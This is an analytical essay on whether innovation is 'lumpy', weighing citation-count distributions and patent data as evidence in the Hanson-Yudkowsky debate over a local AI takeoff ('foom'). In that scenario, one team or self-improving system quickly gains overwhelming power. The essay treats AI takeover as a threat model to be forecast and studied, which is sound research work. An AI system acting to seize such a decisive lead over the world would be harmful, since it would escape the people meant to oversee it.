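# Citation counts, patent values and the lumpiness of innovation as evidence about jumps in AI capability

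## What it means for innovation to be lumpy, and how it is measured

Lumpiness is the degree to which progress in an area comes from a few large innovations instead of many small ones. The idea is central to the economist Robin Hanson's argument about whether one insight could put one artificial intelligence (AI) team far ahead of everyone else. If AI research occasionally produces insights that large, a team that finds one and keeps it secret might gain a very large lead. Such a lead is much harder to gain if progress is a slow accumulation of small improvements by many people. Hanson holds the second view. His evidence comes mostly from outside AI: how often researchers cite one another's papers, how much patents are worth, and how machines such as locomotives improved over the decades.

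### The debate of 2008

The argument goes back to late 2008, when Hanson shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself might very quickly go from being insignificant to having no serious competitors. They called this "foom". It is also called local takeoff, meaning that one AI system or team quickly becomes far more capable than the rest of the world's. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's sketch of the scenario, in which a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds and applies one big innovation in AI software architecture (the overall design of the system).

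*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and the transcript of a live debate they held in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Both thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century, and both accepted that writing such a system by hand would take a few big insights and many small ones. Hanson also expected fast change, but spread across the world. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-written system would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10%.

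At first lumpiness was one of fifteen factors that Hanson listed in November 2008 as influencing how far the best firm in a competition ends up ahead of the others. Under "Lumpy Design", he said that the more a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones, the more the competitors' results will differ. Other factors concerned how easily rivals can copy one another, how unequal their resources are, and how much one win helps toward the next. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, notably what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output turns back into an input. So a big lead can have causes other than a big lump, and a big lump may not produce a big lead if rivals copy it.

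Hanson's test case in those early posts was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team showed the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. This looks like an excellent head start, but the team never came close to displacing anyone. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He therefore doubted that it would have made much difference even if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern tools. One case can't settle much, and Yudkowsky cited human brains, which did take over, as a case on the other side.

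By December the dispute had narrowed. Yudkowsky asked how much of the AI problem compresses to large insights and how much is unavoidable "nitty-gritty". He answered that intelligence is mostly architecture, and architecture mostly deep insights. Hanson granted that evolution is a clumsy designer, so substantial architectural improvements probably exist. But he did not see how this showed what architecture contributes compared with the knowledge a mind contains, or how easy the improvements would be to find. At the live debate in 2011 he compared intelligence to the quality of New York City, which lies in thousands of little things, while Yudkowsky compared it to a car, which has a design and a function. In his closing remarks Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson about what was in dispute. He said Hanson's position depends on the causes of intelligence dividing very finely into little pieces that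 people develop in many different places, and that the world did not look like that to him. A few days later Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights are.

Hanson used the same formulation in March 2018, when he wrote on Overcoming Bias that unusual lumpiness was the main reason he understood for expecting AI progress to be local. In another passage, quoted in the LessWrong post *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he objects that foom postulates "a quite unusual lumpiness" compared with the history of innovation, including in computers and machine learning.

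### Lumps and top shares

A lump is a single innovation that accounts for a large share of the progress in its area. Lumpiness is the degree to which progress is concentrated in a few lumps. Hanson has used two slightly different definitions. In the 2018 post, progress is lumpy when it arrives in fewer, larger packages. In a 2016 post, also on Overcoming Bias, he called innovations lumpy when the gain relative to effort varies over a wide range. A very large project with a very large result is a lump by the 2018 definition, though its gain per unit of effort may be ordinary. Citation counts and patent values measure the size of the result but not the effort, so they are evidence about lumpiness in the 2018 sense.

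Measuring lumpiness requires a set of innovations and a size for each. The standard summary is the top share, the fraction of the total size that the largest innovations account for. The share of the top 1% would be 1% if all innovations were the same size, and 100% if a single innovation accounted for the whole total.

Measured lumpiness depends on what is counted as one innovation. An analyst who enters Engelbart's 1968 demonstration as one innovation will find computing lumpier than one who enters the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing separately. A top share also contains no information about timing. Two areas can have the same top share even if capability climbs steadily in one and stands still for years before rising suddenly in the other. Citation and patent data therefore bear directly only on how unequal contributions are, not on how suddenly capability rises.

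### The lognormal distribution

Most citation counts, patent values and incomes are small, but a few are enormous, so the average is well above the typical value. Human height, by contrast, roughly follows a bell curve, with most people near the average and nobody ten times as tall as anybody else.

A lognormal distribution is one of the two standard descriptions of such data. The natural logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, so each equal step along the curve multiplies the size by a constant factor, whereas for height it would add a constant number of centimetres. The factor depends on the spread of the curve, written sigma squared. In *Universality of citation distributions*, Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) fitted a sigma squared of 1.3 to citation counts across many fields. One standard deviation, sigma, is then 1.14, and an item one standard deviation above the median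 (the item in the middle of the ranking) is about 3.1 times the median size. An item two standard deviations above is about 10 times the median size, and an item three above is about 31 times. About one item in six lies more than one standard deviation above the median, one in 44 more than two, and one in 740 more than three.

The top shares can be calculated by weighting each item by its size, which shows how the total is distributed. The result is another bell curve of the same width, shifted upward by sigma standard deviations, or 1.14 here. The top 1% of items begins 2.33 standard deviations above the original median, which is 1.19 above the median of the shifted curve. About 12% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the top 1% of items hold about 12% of the total. The same calculation gives the top 10% about 44% and the bottom half about 13%.

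It also reports a result useful for Hanson's argument, that about 72% of the items are smaller than average and together hold only 28% of the total.

A lognormal distribution can be mildly or extremely unequal, depending on its spread. At a sigma squared of 4, the top 1% would hold 37% of the total.

### The power-law tail

The other standard description covers only the tail of the distribution, meaning its largest items. In a power-law tail, the chance that an item exceeds size $x$ falls as $x^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the tail exponent. Doubling $x$ divides the number of items above it by four when $\alpha = 2$ but only by two when $\alpha = 1$, so a smaller $\alpha$ means larger extremes.

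In a power law, the share of items above a given size that are also above twice that size is the same at every size, whereas in a lognormal it shrinks as size increases. In the lognormal with sigma squared 1.3, about 2.2% of items exceed ten times the median, 0.43% exceed twenty times and 0.06% exceed forty times. The first doubling of the threshold cuts the number of items by a factor of five, the second by a factor of seven, and later doublings by even more.

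The top share of a pure power law, one that holds for every item from the smallest up, can be derived in a few lines of algebra. Let the smallest item have size 1.

1. The top fraction $q$ of items begins at the size $q^{-1/\alpha}$. At alpha 2, the top 1% begins at size 10.
2. Because the tail has the same shape at every scale, the items above any threshold average $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ times that threshold, provided alpha is greater than 1. At alpha 2 that is twice the threshold, so the top 1% average 20, while all items together average 2.
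3. The top group's average is thus $q^{-1/\alpha}$ times the overall average. Multiply by the group's size, $q$, and its share of the total is

$$q^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

At alpha 2, the top 1% hold 10% of the total. At alpha 1.5 they hold 22%, and at alpha 1.2 they hold 46%. The table lists these shares alongside those for the lognormal.

| Distribution | Top 0.1% hold | Top 1% hold | Top 10% hold | Bottom half holds |
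|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, sigma squared 1.3 | 2.6% | 12% | 44% | 13% |
| Power law, alpha 2 | 3.2% | 10% | 32% | 29% |
| Power law, alpha 1.5 | 10% | 22% | 46% | 21% |
| Power law, alpha 1.2 | 32% | 46% | 68% | 11% |

In the first two rows, the lognormal is more unequal than the power law at alpha 2 at the 10% and 1% marks, but less unequal at 0.1%. Among the top one item in a million, the power law's share is nearly seven times the lognormal's. Someone who compared the two only at the top 10% would therefore wrongly pick the lognormal as the likelier source of extremely large values. Data on such extremes are scarce. A collection of 1,000 papers has ten in its top 1% and one in its top 0.1%, so a sample of ordinary size may fit either curve tolerably well. Real data also rarely follow a power law throughout. Usually only the upper part does, if any part does, so the formula makes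 the data look more regular than they are.

As alpha falls toward 1, the exponent in the formula falls toward zero, and any top fraction, however small, comes to hold nearly everything. At 1 or below, the formula fails because the distribution has no finite average, and the total of an actual collection depends on its few largest items. At alpha 0.5, for instance, the sum of all the items averages only about twice the largest one, whether the collection has a thousand items or a million. At exactly 1, the largest item's share shrinks as the collection grows, but very slowly, roughly in proportion to one over the logarithm of the number of items.

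### Where "few" ends

These figures can be used to test Robin Hanson's claim that most of the value of innovation lies in many small contributions. He applied this claim to citations in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. He said citations are "not that lumpy" because most papers have few of them and the few most-cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of the total.

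If citations follow a lognormal distribution with a sigma squared of 1.3, whether Hanson's claim is true depends on how "the few" and small contributions are defined. If "the few" are the top 1% of papers, he is right, because the other papers receive 88% of citations. If they are the top 10%, the rest still receive a slim majority, 56%. If they are the top 13%, the two groups receive about equal shares. But if a small contribution is any paper with fewer citations than average, the claim is false, because those papers receive 28% of citations.

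The tail exponent changes the answer just as much. Under a pure power law with alpha 2, the top quarter of items account for half the total. At alpha 1.5 the top eighth do, which is almost exactly the lognormal's figure, and at alpha 1.2 the top 1.6% do. In that last case it would be strange to say that most of the value lies in small items, even though nearly all items are small.

Issa Rice ran into the same difficulty in *Lumpiness*, a personal wiki page of notes on Hanson's use of the word. Rice could not tell how uneven a distribution has to be before it counts as lumpy, and wondered why Hanson would deny that citations are lumpy when power laws seem lumpy by nature. Hanson's usage makes more sense when compared with the extreme he has in mind. In the 2019 interview he called the foom scenario "maximally lumpy", with everything showing up at one point. Next to that, a top 1% with 12%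 of the total is modest, though a distribution could be much more uneven than this without being maximally lumpy.

For judging whether an AI team could jump ahead on one insight, the share of the total held by the single largest contribution is probably a better measure than the share held by the top 1%. In a field with 10,000 contributions, the top 1% contains 100 of them, very likely from dozens of teams. Under the lognormal, the largest item's share is typically around 9% in a collection of 100 items, 2% in one of 1,000, and 0.4% in one of 10,000. Under a power law with 10,000 items, it is nearer 2% at alpha 1.5 and 5% at alpha 1.2.

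The drop from 9% to 0.4% comes entirely from widening the collection, because the distribution stays the same. Hanson made the same point about economies in his 2016 post, where he observed that a single innovation can matter a great deal to one firm's product but hardly at all to a nation, which pools the work of many firms. So a lump in the design of a Go-playing program need not be a lump in AI as a whole.

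Rice also asked whether the argument for foom might work even with typical lumpiness. It would not if a team's lead is proportional to the size of its contribution and citation counts measure those sizes roughly correctly, because the best of 10,000 contributions would then make up 0.4% of the total. Both conditions are open to dispute.

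## Robin Hanson's argument, step by step

Hanson made the argument piecemeal, in a 2016 blog post, a March 2018 blog post and the 2019 interview with AI Impacts. Both posts replied to Yudkowsky, who had pointed to DeepMind's Go-playing programs (AlphaGo in 2016, its successor AlphaGo Zero by 2018) as support for his side of the 2008 debate. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. One AI team is likely to get far ahead of all the others only if AI progress is unusually lumpy.
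2. In innovation at large, most of the value lies in many small innovations.
3. The distribution of citations is nearly the same in every research field, once one divides each paper's count by the average for its field and year.
4. If progress in some field were much lumpier than elsewhere, citations in that field would be lumpier too.
5. So, unless citations in machine learning turn out to be unusually concentrated, AI research is probably about as lumpy as other research.
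6. So a local takeoff is unlikely.

Premise 1 is somewhat stronger than what Hanson wrote. He called unusual lumpiness the main reason for expecting local progress, which leaves room for other reasons, such as Yudkowsky's recursivity.

In 2016 Hanson also argued that a local takeoff requires more than a lumpy innovation. Ordinary products and software, he wrote, have a typical pattern of innovation scope, cost, value, team size and sharing between teams. If that pattern also holds for the first human-level AI, many teams in many firms will build it, and none will be very far ahead. A local takeoff therefore requires a small team that shares little to find something lumpier and far more general than the pattern suggests. Hanson guessed that people who expect this think AI depends more on mathematics and basic theory than other software does. He thought that most innovation comes from detailed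 practice and only a small fraction from abstract theory.

Step 5 was a prediction when Hanson made it in March 2018, because he offered no citation data on machine learning. He expected the field to look like the others. He pointed out that data should already exist to check this, even against the narrower view that only machine learning was lumpy, and only in the past five years.

Hanson's conclusion is probabilistic. He told AI Impacts that the most reasonable default is for future AI progress to look like past progress in computer science and in technology generally. He has never put the chance of a local takeoff at zero, but he asks people who expect one to show why the default fails.

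### The general claim and the comparative claim

The list contains two claims about lumpiness. Premise 2 is the general claim that most of the value in innovation lies in many small contributions. Step 5 is the comparative claim that AI research is no lumpier than other research, and it rests on the citation data and on the link between progress and citations (premises 3 and 4).

Hanson's argument depends on two premises, that innovation in general comes mostly in small pieces and that AI is no lumpier than other fields. If every field advanced by rare giant leaps, one AI team could easily get far ahead even if AI were no lumpier than the rest. And AI might be an exception even if innovation in general came in small pieces.

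Hanson supports the general claim mainly with research on innovation and with industrial examples such as locomotives. He also gives the reason he had drawn from Engelbart's case, that big insights need many small ones before they work. He told AI Impacts that this smooths the pace of progress in most areas. For software, he argued in 2016 that broadly capable products such as operating systems come from much larger teams, so any one innovation makes less difference to overall performance.

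Hanson uses citations to support both claims. In the interview, he said that citation lumpiness seems to be the same in every field, even mathematics, where people like to think a few powerful results are the essence of the subject. His remark that citations are "not that lumpy" is a separate claim, because citations could be equally lumpy in every field and still be extremely lumpy.

The general claim, unlike the comparative claim, also requires citation counts to be roughly proportional to the size of contributions. Suppose importance rises with the square of citations, so that a paper with ten times the citations matters a hundred times as much. If citations follow a lognormal distribution with sigma squared 1.3, importance then follows one with sigma squared 5.2, and the top 1% of papers account for about 48% of all importance instead of 12%. That would be a serious problem for the general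 claim, so far as it rests on citations.

The comparative claim would still hold, because squaring the values in every field leaves the fields equally lumpy. It fails only if importance relates to citations differently across fields in a way that hides real differences in lumpiness. Hanson acknowledged one such possibility within days of the 2018 post, that citations might follow an advance's rank in its field rather than its size, but he thought it unlikely.

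In the interview he also drew a conclusion from the same premises about how much warning people would get. If human-level AI arrives in one lump after an average wait of two centuries, it has a 1-in-200 chance of arriving each year, including next year, and Hanson agreed that this would justify some early preparation. If it takes many small steps, it will arrive perhaps 10% sooner or later than expected, and people will see it coming.

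A simple model reproduces his 10%. If AI requires $n$ equal steps that arrive at random times, the standard deviation of the total wait is the average wait divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With one step the standard deviation equals the average wait, and with 100 steps it is 10% of the average. Unequal steps make the date harder to predict. If the 100 steps vary in size like the lognormal with sigma squared 1.3, the figure rises to about 19%, still far below the 100% for a single step.

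### Whether ordinary lumpiness is enough

In *Lumpiness*, Issa Rice asks whether foom might need only typical lumpiness, which puts the word "unusually" in premise 1 in doubt. If typical lumpiness is enough, the claim that machine learning is no lumpier than other fields offers no reassurance. Machine learning could have the same citation curve as botany, and one team could still gain a decisive lead.

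In 2016, Hanson wrote that single innovations matter much less to nations than to firms, so nations grow much more steadily. He then defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) of near-human level as software with near-human competence across almost the entire range of mental tasks that matter to an economy. That range is more like a nation's than a firm's, whereas a Go program has only the range of an ordinary product.

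Hanson made the point more generally in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (June 2022), writing that "lumpy local changes aggregate into smoother change over wider scopes." "Mental tasks" is a broader category than energy, transport or shelter, so a breakthrough big relative to all mental tasks would have to be bigger than a breakthrough in any of those. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), he added that language, writing and electronic computing all look like big improvements in how people innovate, yet none seems to have changed the growth rate at the time, though he thought they were plausibly important as enabling factors.

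Suppose general ability is the sum of ability in 100 equally important areas. An innovation that makes a system ten times better in one area raises the total by 9%. With 1,000 areas, it raises the total by 0.9%. So overall ability can climb smoothly even if research is quite lumpy within each area, and normal lumpiness would not be enough for a local takeoff.

This works only if innovations improve one area at a time. An innovation that made a system ten times better in all 100 areas would raise the total tenfold. Hanson acknowledged in 2016 that innovations vary in generality and that this contributes to the variation in lumpiness. His example was a better washing machine, which washes many kinds of clothes better. So his answer to Rice depends on how general AI innovations are. Citation counts are weak evidence of generality, because a paper can collect thousands of citations from people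 who all work on the same narrow problem.

The comparison with nations has another gap. A nation grows steadily partly because it does many different things and partly because its firms trade with and learn from each other and other countries. Human-level AI would also do many different things, but it would have the second advantage only if the teams building it shared their work, and a secretive lab might not. Hanson expects sharing because most software developers already rely on tools that many other teams also use.

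Hanson grants exceptions even at the widest scopes, and in 2018 he named nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. The usual pattern of innovation therefore includes an occasional enormous lump, so Rice is right that showing AI to be typical does not settle the matter. Hanson's argument has to rest on the claim that typical innovations are small relative to something as broad as human-level AI.

### Lumpy innovation and lumpy services

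Human-level AI that covers a nation's range of tasks could be one system or many. Hanson discussed this in February 2019 in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post about Eric Drexler's book-length report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler proposed that advanced AI could consist of many specific services, often from separate firms. Each would do a task so narrow that taking over the world would not help with it, and learning a task would be a separate service from performing it.

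Hanson saw Drexler's argument as similar to his own, except that it concerns the lumpiness of tasks rather than of innovation. A service is lumpy if it covers a wide set of tasks and splitting it up would make it much less efficient. This is a property of the product, whereas the lumpiness of innovation describes how progress divides among discoveries, and either can occur without the other. Several rival firms could each sell one system that does nearly everything and improve it through thousands of small changes. Or, in a market of narrow services, one firm could find a breakthrough that put it years ahead in translation but in nothing else.

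Drexler's critics mostly expected single systems to handle large lumps of tasks. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that systems trained end to end, as a single whole, have tended to beat systems assembled from designed parts, and he expected one unified agent to do most tasks better than a collection of services. Another critic noted that if many services need similar faculties, merging those services may be more efficient.

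Hanson compared this with the old question of firm size. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant monopolies. Economists have since studied what makes it cheaper for a firm to make something than to buy it, and Hanson wrote that most of them do not think unregulated firms would become huge. He also thought it a vast exaggeration to conclude that, because machine-learning systems are opaque, much broader ones would have little internal structure.

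The dispute matters for the scope argument. If Drexler is right, a big innovation in one service mostly improves that service alone. If his critics are right, one firm may own a system that uses the same core for every task, so an improvement to the core would affect all of them at once. Steady progress across the industry would then depend on several firms having such systems and learning from one another.

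### What would change his mind

Hanson has said several times what evidence would change his mind. In 2016 he asked for a formal dataset of software projects and innovations. If some subset of AI programs clearly had more economic scope, more generality and lumpier gains than the rest, analysts could use the data to estimate the chance that one small team would end up with a large share of the world's AGI power. Of the evidence he has requested, this dataset comes closest to answering Rice's question, because it would measure how general innovations are as well as how large.

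In March 2018 Hanson named two other kinds of evidence: unusually lumpy citations in recent machine-learning research, which would count directly against the comparative claim, and "two big lumps in a row". He argued that a single gain like AlphaGo Zero should barely change anyone's estimate of how AI progress is distributed, just as one big earthquake barely changes estimates of how earthquakes are distributed.

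The analogy holds when people already know the distribution well, as they do for earthquakes. It is weaker when they are unsure about the tail. Among 1,000 innovations, the chance that at least one is more than 100 times the size of the median is about 3% under the lognormal with sigma squared 1.3, and about 86% under a power law with alpha 1.2. For someone undecided between the two, seeing such an innovation would therefore favour the power law by more than 30 to 1. But it is hard to establish that an innovation really is 100 times the median.

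In the 2019 interview, Hanson asked for a metric that would weigh each AI advance by its importance, so that researchers could track the size of improvements over time. He also recalled a blog post comparing AlphaGo with earlier Go programs, in which AlphaGo looked well ahead of the trend over time but on trend relative to the computing power that went into it. Whether an advance looks like a jump can therefore depend on what it is plotted against. He said the most obvious thing that would change his mind was a big innovation that made a big difference to a system's performance, and he suggested experiments to find out how much architecture matters. Evidence of an important architectural difference between human and other primate brains would also influence him.

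### Restatements in 2023

By 2023 Hanson was putting the argument in terms of the world economy. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply to one of his posts that year, quotes him saying that the economy's doubling time has been relatively steady because innovations are typically tiny compared with the whole economy. He still thought that sometime in the next few centuries the economy would probably go through a transition lasting roughly a decade, most likely because of AI, after which it might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. Unlike this economy-wide change, a local takeoff would also require the venture that found the key innovation to keep others from using it while its power grew explosively.

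The critic did not see what rule justifies this kind of extrapolation. To judge whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would cause human extinction, the critic argued, we would work out its physical effects, and it would not matter that past economic transitions took much longer than an explosion. Hanson answered that the critic had appealed only to uncertainty and offered no other basis for estimating such rates. Both have a point. Historical rates are a poor guide to an event whose mechanism is well understood, but nobody understands the mechanism of a local takeoff as well as physicists understand a bomb.

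In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, published in Quillette in April 2023, Hanson restated his general claim that most innovation across human and biological history has been incremental. He added that even in the industrial revolution and the computer age, "fast" has not meant "lumpy". On this view, rapid AI progress is not evidence against his claim as long as it comes from many contributions.

He still put the chance of foom at "much less than one percent", according to passages quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. His reasons included doubts that capable AIs naturally become agents or that their values would change radically as they grow. Three other reasons concern technology in general. Very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that broadly improve abilities and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long, so an advance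 that meets all three conditions must be rarer still.

How much rarer depends on whether the conditions are independent. If each holds independently for one technology in ten, all three hold for one in 1,000. But a commenter on the forum post thought the first two were quite correlated, and Hanson's 2016 remark that generality contributes to lumpiness supports this. If half of all broadly useful technologies were also very lumpy, the figure would be one in 200. In a later debate, Hanson said that anyone who thinks such assumptions go together has to say what underlying event would cause them all. One candidate would be a discovery that made machines better at learning almost every kind of task.

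## Whether citation counts look alike in every field

The comparative claim depends on citations being about equally lumpy in every field. Hanson took this premise from a review in *Science* for a March 2018 post on Overcoming Bias. The finding goes back to a 2008 study by Radicchi and colleagues, and other researchers have since tested it on far more papers. It holds roughly, but least well among the most-cited papers, which matter most to an argument about lumps.

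### One curve for fourteen fields

Radicchi and colleagues used the Web of Science, a large citation database, to count citations to journal articles and letters, most of them published in 1999. Raw counts depend heavily on a field's citation habits. A paper with 100 citations was about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. To remove this difference, they divided each paper's count by the average for its field and year to get a rescaled citation count. On this scale, an aerospace paper with 20 citations scores 3.5, while a developmental biology paper with 100 scores 2.6.

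After the division, the curves for all 14 fields nearly coincided, and a single lognormal distribution with a sigma squared of 1.3 fitted them all. The division sets every field's average to 1, so any difference in lumpiness has to appear in sigma squared, the only number left to fit. When the researchers fitted the fields separately, sigma squared ranged from 1.0 to 1.8. At those two extremes, the top 1% of papers would hold 9% and 16% of a field's citations. Some of the range is estimation error, and only anaesthesiology, at 1.8, lay more than two standard deviations from any other field.

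The study also gives enough detail to work out the share held by the single most-cited paper. In astronomy, 7,399 papers averaged 23.77 citations each, or about 176,000 in all. The most-cited paper had 1,028 of them, which is 0.6%. The same calculation for other fields gives these figures:

| Field and year | Papers | Sigma squared | Share of the most-cited paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1999 | 8,440 | 1.3 | 0.4% |
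| Astronomy, 1999 | 7,399 | 1.1 | 0.6% |
| Nuclear physics, 1999 | 3,965 | 1.4 | 1.0% |
| Anaesthesiology, 1999 | 3,472 | 1.8 | 0.6% |
| Aerospace engineering, 1999 | 1,070 | 1.4 | 1.6% |
| Cybernetics, 1999 | 704 | 1.3 | 1.7% |
| Neuroimaging, 1990 | 444 | 1.1 | 4.6% |

The top paper's share of citations depends mainly on how many papers are in the set. Anaesthesiology has the highest sigma squared, but its top paper's share is unremarkable. Neuroimaging in 1990 was so small that one paper received nearly a twentieth of the citations. No single paper comes close to dominating a field's work for a year.

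*The skewness of computer science* (2009) points out that cybernetics is the category closest to computer science in this set. Citation counts in cybernetics look ordinary, but the 704 papers are much older than modern machine learning. They also come from journals, whereas computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences.

### Where the curves part

Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, repeated the exercise with ten years of citations to about 750,000 papers from 1999 in 184 fields, including the social sciences. Across all fields together, 10% of papers had more than 2.36 times the average number of citations for their field. If every field followed the same curve, about 10% of the papers in each would pass that mark, and chance alone would put about 13 fields below 9% or above 11%. There were 55 such fields, ranging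 from crystallography, at 7%, to the materials science of paper and wood, at 14%.

Chance can't fully explain the differences between fields, because fields with a high share in 1999 also tended to have one in 1994. Much of the disagreement came from uncited papers, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out. About two thirds of petroleum engineering papers were still uncited after ten years, compared with almost none in behavioural science. When Waltman and colleagues also left out uncited papers, only 23 of 176 fields fell outside the band, against about 14 expected.

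They also found that fields differed much more when they counted three years of citations instead of ten. This casts some doubt on Hanson's suggestion that citations could test even the past five years of machine learning, because the common curve fits worst for papers that have had little time to collect citations.

Sharing the 10% mark is also weak evidence that two fields are equally lumpy. Among cited papers, the top 10% begins at 2.25 times the average. In a lognormal with sigma squared 1.3, 10.0% of papers exceed that mark. With sigma squared 3, 9.1% do, which is still inside the band. The share barely changes because a wider spread raises the highest counts but also pushes the typical paper further below the average, and the two effects almost cancel near the 10% mark. Yet the top 1% of papers receive 12% of citations in the first distribution and 28% in the second.

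In *Power laws in citation distributions*, Brzezinski (2015) counted five years of citations for each of 2.2 million articles from 1998 to 2002 in Scopus, another citation database, and fitted a power law to the most-cited papers in each of 27 broad fields. The tail exponent alpha ran from about 1.8 in computer science, which had the heaviest fitted tail, to 3.7 in neuroscience. Medicine came closest to computer science, at 2.1. (His published figures are higher by 1 because they describe the chance of a paper getting exactly a given number of citations, not the chance of exceeding it.)

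That is evidence against the comparative claim, though weaker than it first appears. In computer science, a pure power law failed Brzezinski's goodness-of-fit test, and a lognormal fit better. The most-cited computer science paper had 2,737 citations, about 0.4% of all citations in a sample of roughly 100,000 papers. The top mathematics paper had about 0.13% in a sample of the same size. Under the lognormal with sigma squared 1.3, the top paper in a set that large would typically hold 0.07%. Computer science may therefore already have been lumpier than most fields at the top two decades ago, but this comparison depends on one paper in each field, and even 0.4% is a small share.

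Physics papers show the same kind of excess. Golosovsky and Solomon (2012), in *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, studied 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s. A lognormal distribution fitted the citation counts badly. A power law fitted 99.955% of the papers, but the remaining 190 or so had even more citations than it predicts. Papers began to exceed the power law's predictions at 1,000 to 1,500 citations.

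On the other hand, Thelwall and Wilson (2015) concluded in *Distributions for Cited Articles from Individual Subjects and Years*, which covered 20 Scopus subjects, that a power law is unsuitable for papers from a single subject and year. The lognormal fitted best in some subjects, and a hooked power law, which bends away from a pure power law at low counts, fitted best in others. Part of the disagreement probably comes from pooling different sets of papers. Traag (2022) reviewed this literature in *Citation models and research evaluation* and judged that citations are approximately lognormal, and that heavier tails most likely arise when researchers mix several lognormal sets, such as papers from different years.

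Radicchi and Castellano, two of the original researchers, responded to the critics with a larger study of three million papers, *A Reverse Engineering Approach to the Suppression of Citation Biases* (2012). They accepted that dividing by the average is not enough for every field. Some fields also need an exponent that stretches or compresses the counts. Most fields have about the same exponent, but some, such as agronomy, do not. Radicchi and Castellano still call the pattern universal, since all the curves belong to one family. But the exponent matters for Hanson's argument, because fields with different exponents differ in lumpiness.

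### How papers collect citations

Researchers often find papers through other papers' reference lists, so a paper tends to gain citations in proportion to those it already has. Its appeal also fades with age. And papers differ in fitness, a quality term for how strongly each one attracts readers. The review that Hanson quoted explains the common curve with a model of this kind. In a well-known version from 2013, by Wang, Song and Barabási, a paper's citation count $C$ grows at the rate

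$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \lambda\,(C + C_0)\,f(t)$$

where $\lambda$ is the paper's fitness, $f(t)$ describes ageing, and $C_0$ is a constant that lets a paper with no citations get its first. This is compound growth at a rate that declines over time. If the ageing function adds up to 1 over the paper's life, the final count is

$$C_\infty = C_0\,(e^{\lambda} - 1)$$

Each extra unit of a paper's fitness, or attractiveness, multiplies its final citation count by about 2.7, except for the least attractive papers. If fitness follows a bell curve, citation counts are roughly lognormal.

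If a paper's importance is closer to its fitness than to its final citation count, then citations exaggerate how unequal contributions are, and innovation is less lumpy than a citation curve suggests. That would support Hanson's argument. But the model's assumption that citations lead to more citations is hard to establish. As Traag explains, a paper that attracts a steady ten citations a year will have many early citations and many later ones without the early ones causing the later ones. The skew in citation counts may reflect only skewed fitness.

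*Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (Golosovsky, 2020) models direct citations, where the citing author found the paper independently, separately from indirect ones, where the author found it in another paper's reference list. Golosovsky fitted the model to 40,195 physics, 6,313 mathematics and 3,043 economics papers, all from 1984. The distributions of fitness, a paper's own tendency to attract citations, were nearly identical across the three fields and roughly lognormal, with sigma between 1.08 and 1.13. Indirect citations spread differently in each field. Rescaled citation counts matched across the fields six years after publication but diverged later. Golosovsky expects the largest differences among highly cited papers, where indirect citations can lead to many more.

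Whether such a process hides real differences in lumpiness depends on what fitness measures. In these models, fitness is whatever leads people to cite a paper. If it reflects the size of an advance, then advances are distributed similarly in three very different disciplines, as Hanson expects. But nobody can check fitness against research quality, because quality can't be observed directly.

Much of the common shape may come from the process of citing itself. *Universality of Citation Distributions for Academic Institutions and Journals* reports that citation counts for the papers of whole universities, which mix many fields, also fall on one lognormal, with a sigma of 1.29. Radicchi and colleagues mention that the votes candidates receive in proportional elections follow a lognormal too, with a sigma squared of about 1.1. If votes follow nearly the same curve as citations in mathematics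 and haematology, the curve is weak evidence about how discoveries vary in size.

Citation habits can also make the largest advances look smaller than they are. A paper lists each source only once, so if the papers in a field cite 30 sources each, no single work can receive more than a thirtieth of the field's citations, even if it produced half of the field's progress. (A work can receive a larger share of the citations to works published in the same year, since a later paper cites only a few works from any one year.) Some ideas also become so familiar that people stop citing their source. Traag gives the example of the Nash equilibrium, a basic concept in game theory that researchers use by name without a reference.

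Social connections play a part too, including in machine learning. *Beyond Content* (Jie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied 17,942 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading machine-learning conferences. Papers by authors well placed in the co-authorship network tended to rank higher in citations for their year, with correlations of up to about 0.4. Adding network position to a model that already used the papers' content reduced its prediction error by only 2.4% to 4.8%. Well-connected authors may also write better papers, so these results don't show how much of a paper's count is undeserved. They also provide little evidence about the most extreme papers, because the study used citation ranks.

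### Rank instead of size

Hanson himself raised a sharper version of this problem in the note of 24 March 2018, about citations that follow an advance's rank instead of its size. Suppose the best four advances in one field improve results by 8%, 6%, 4% and 2%, and the best four in another by 1,000%, 100%, 10% and 1%. If researchers cite the best advance most, the next best somewhat less, and so on, regardless of how far apart the advances are, both fields will have the same citation curve.

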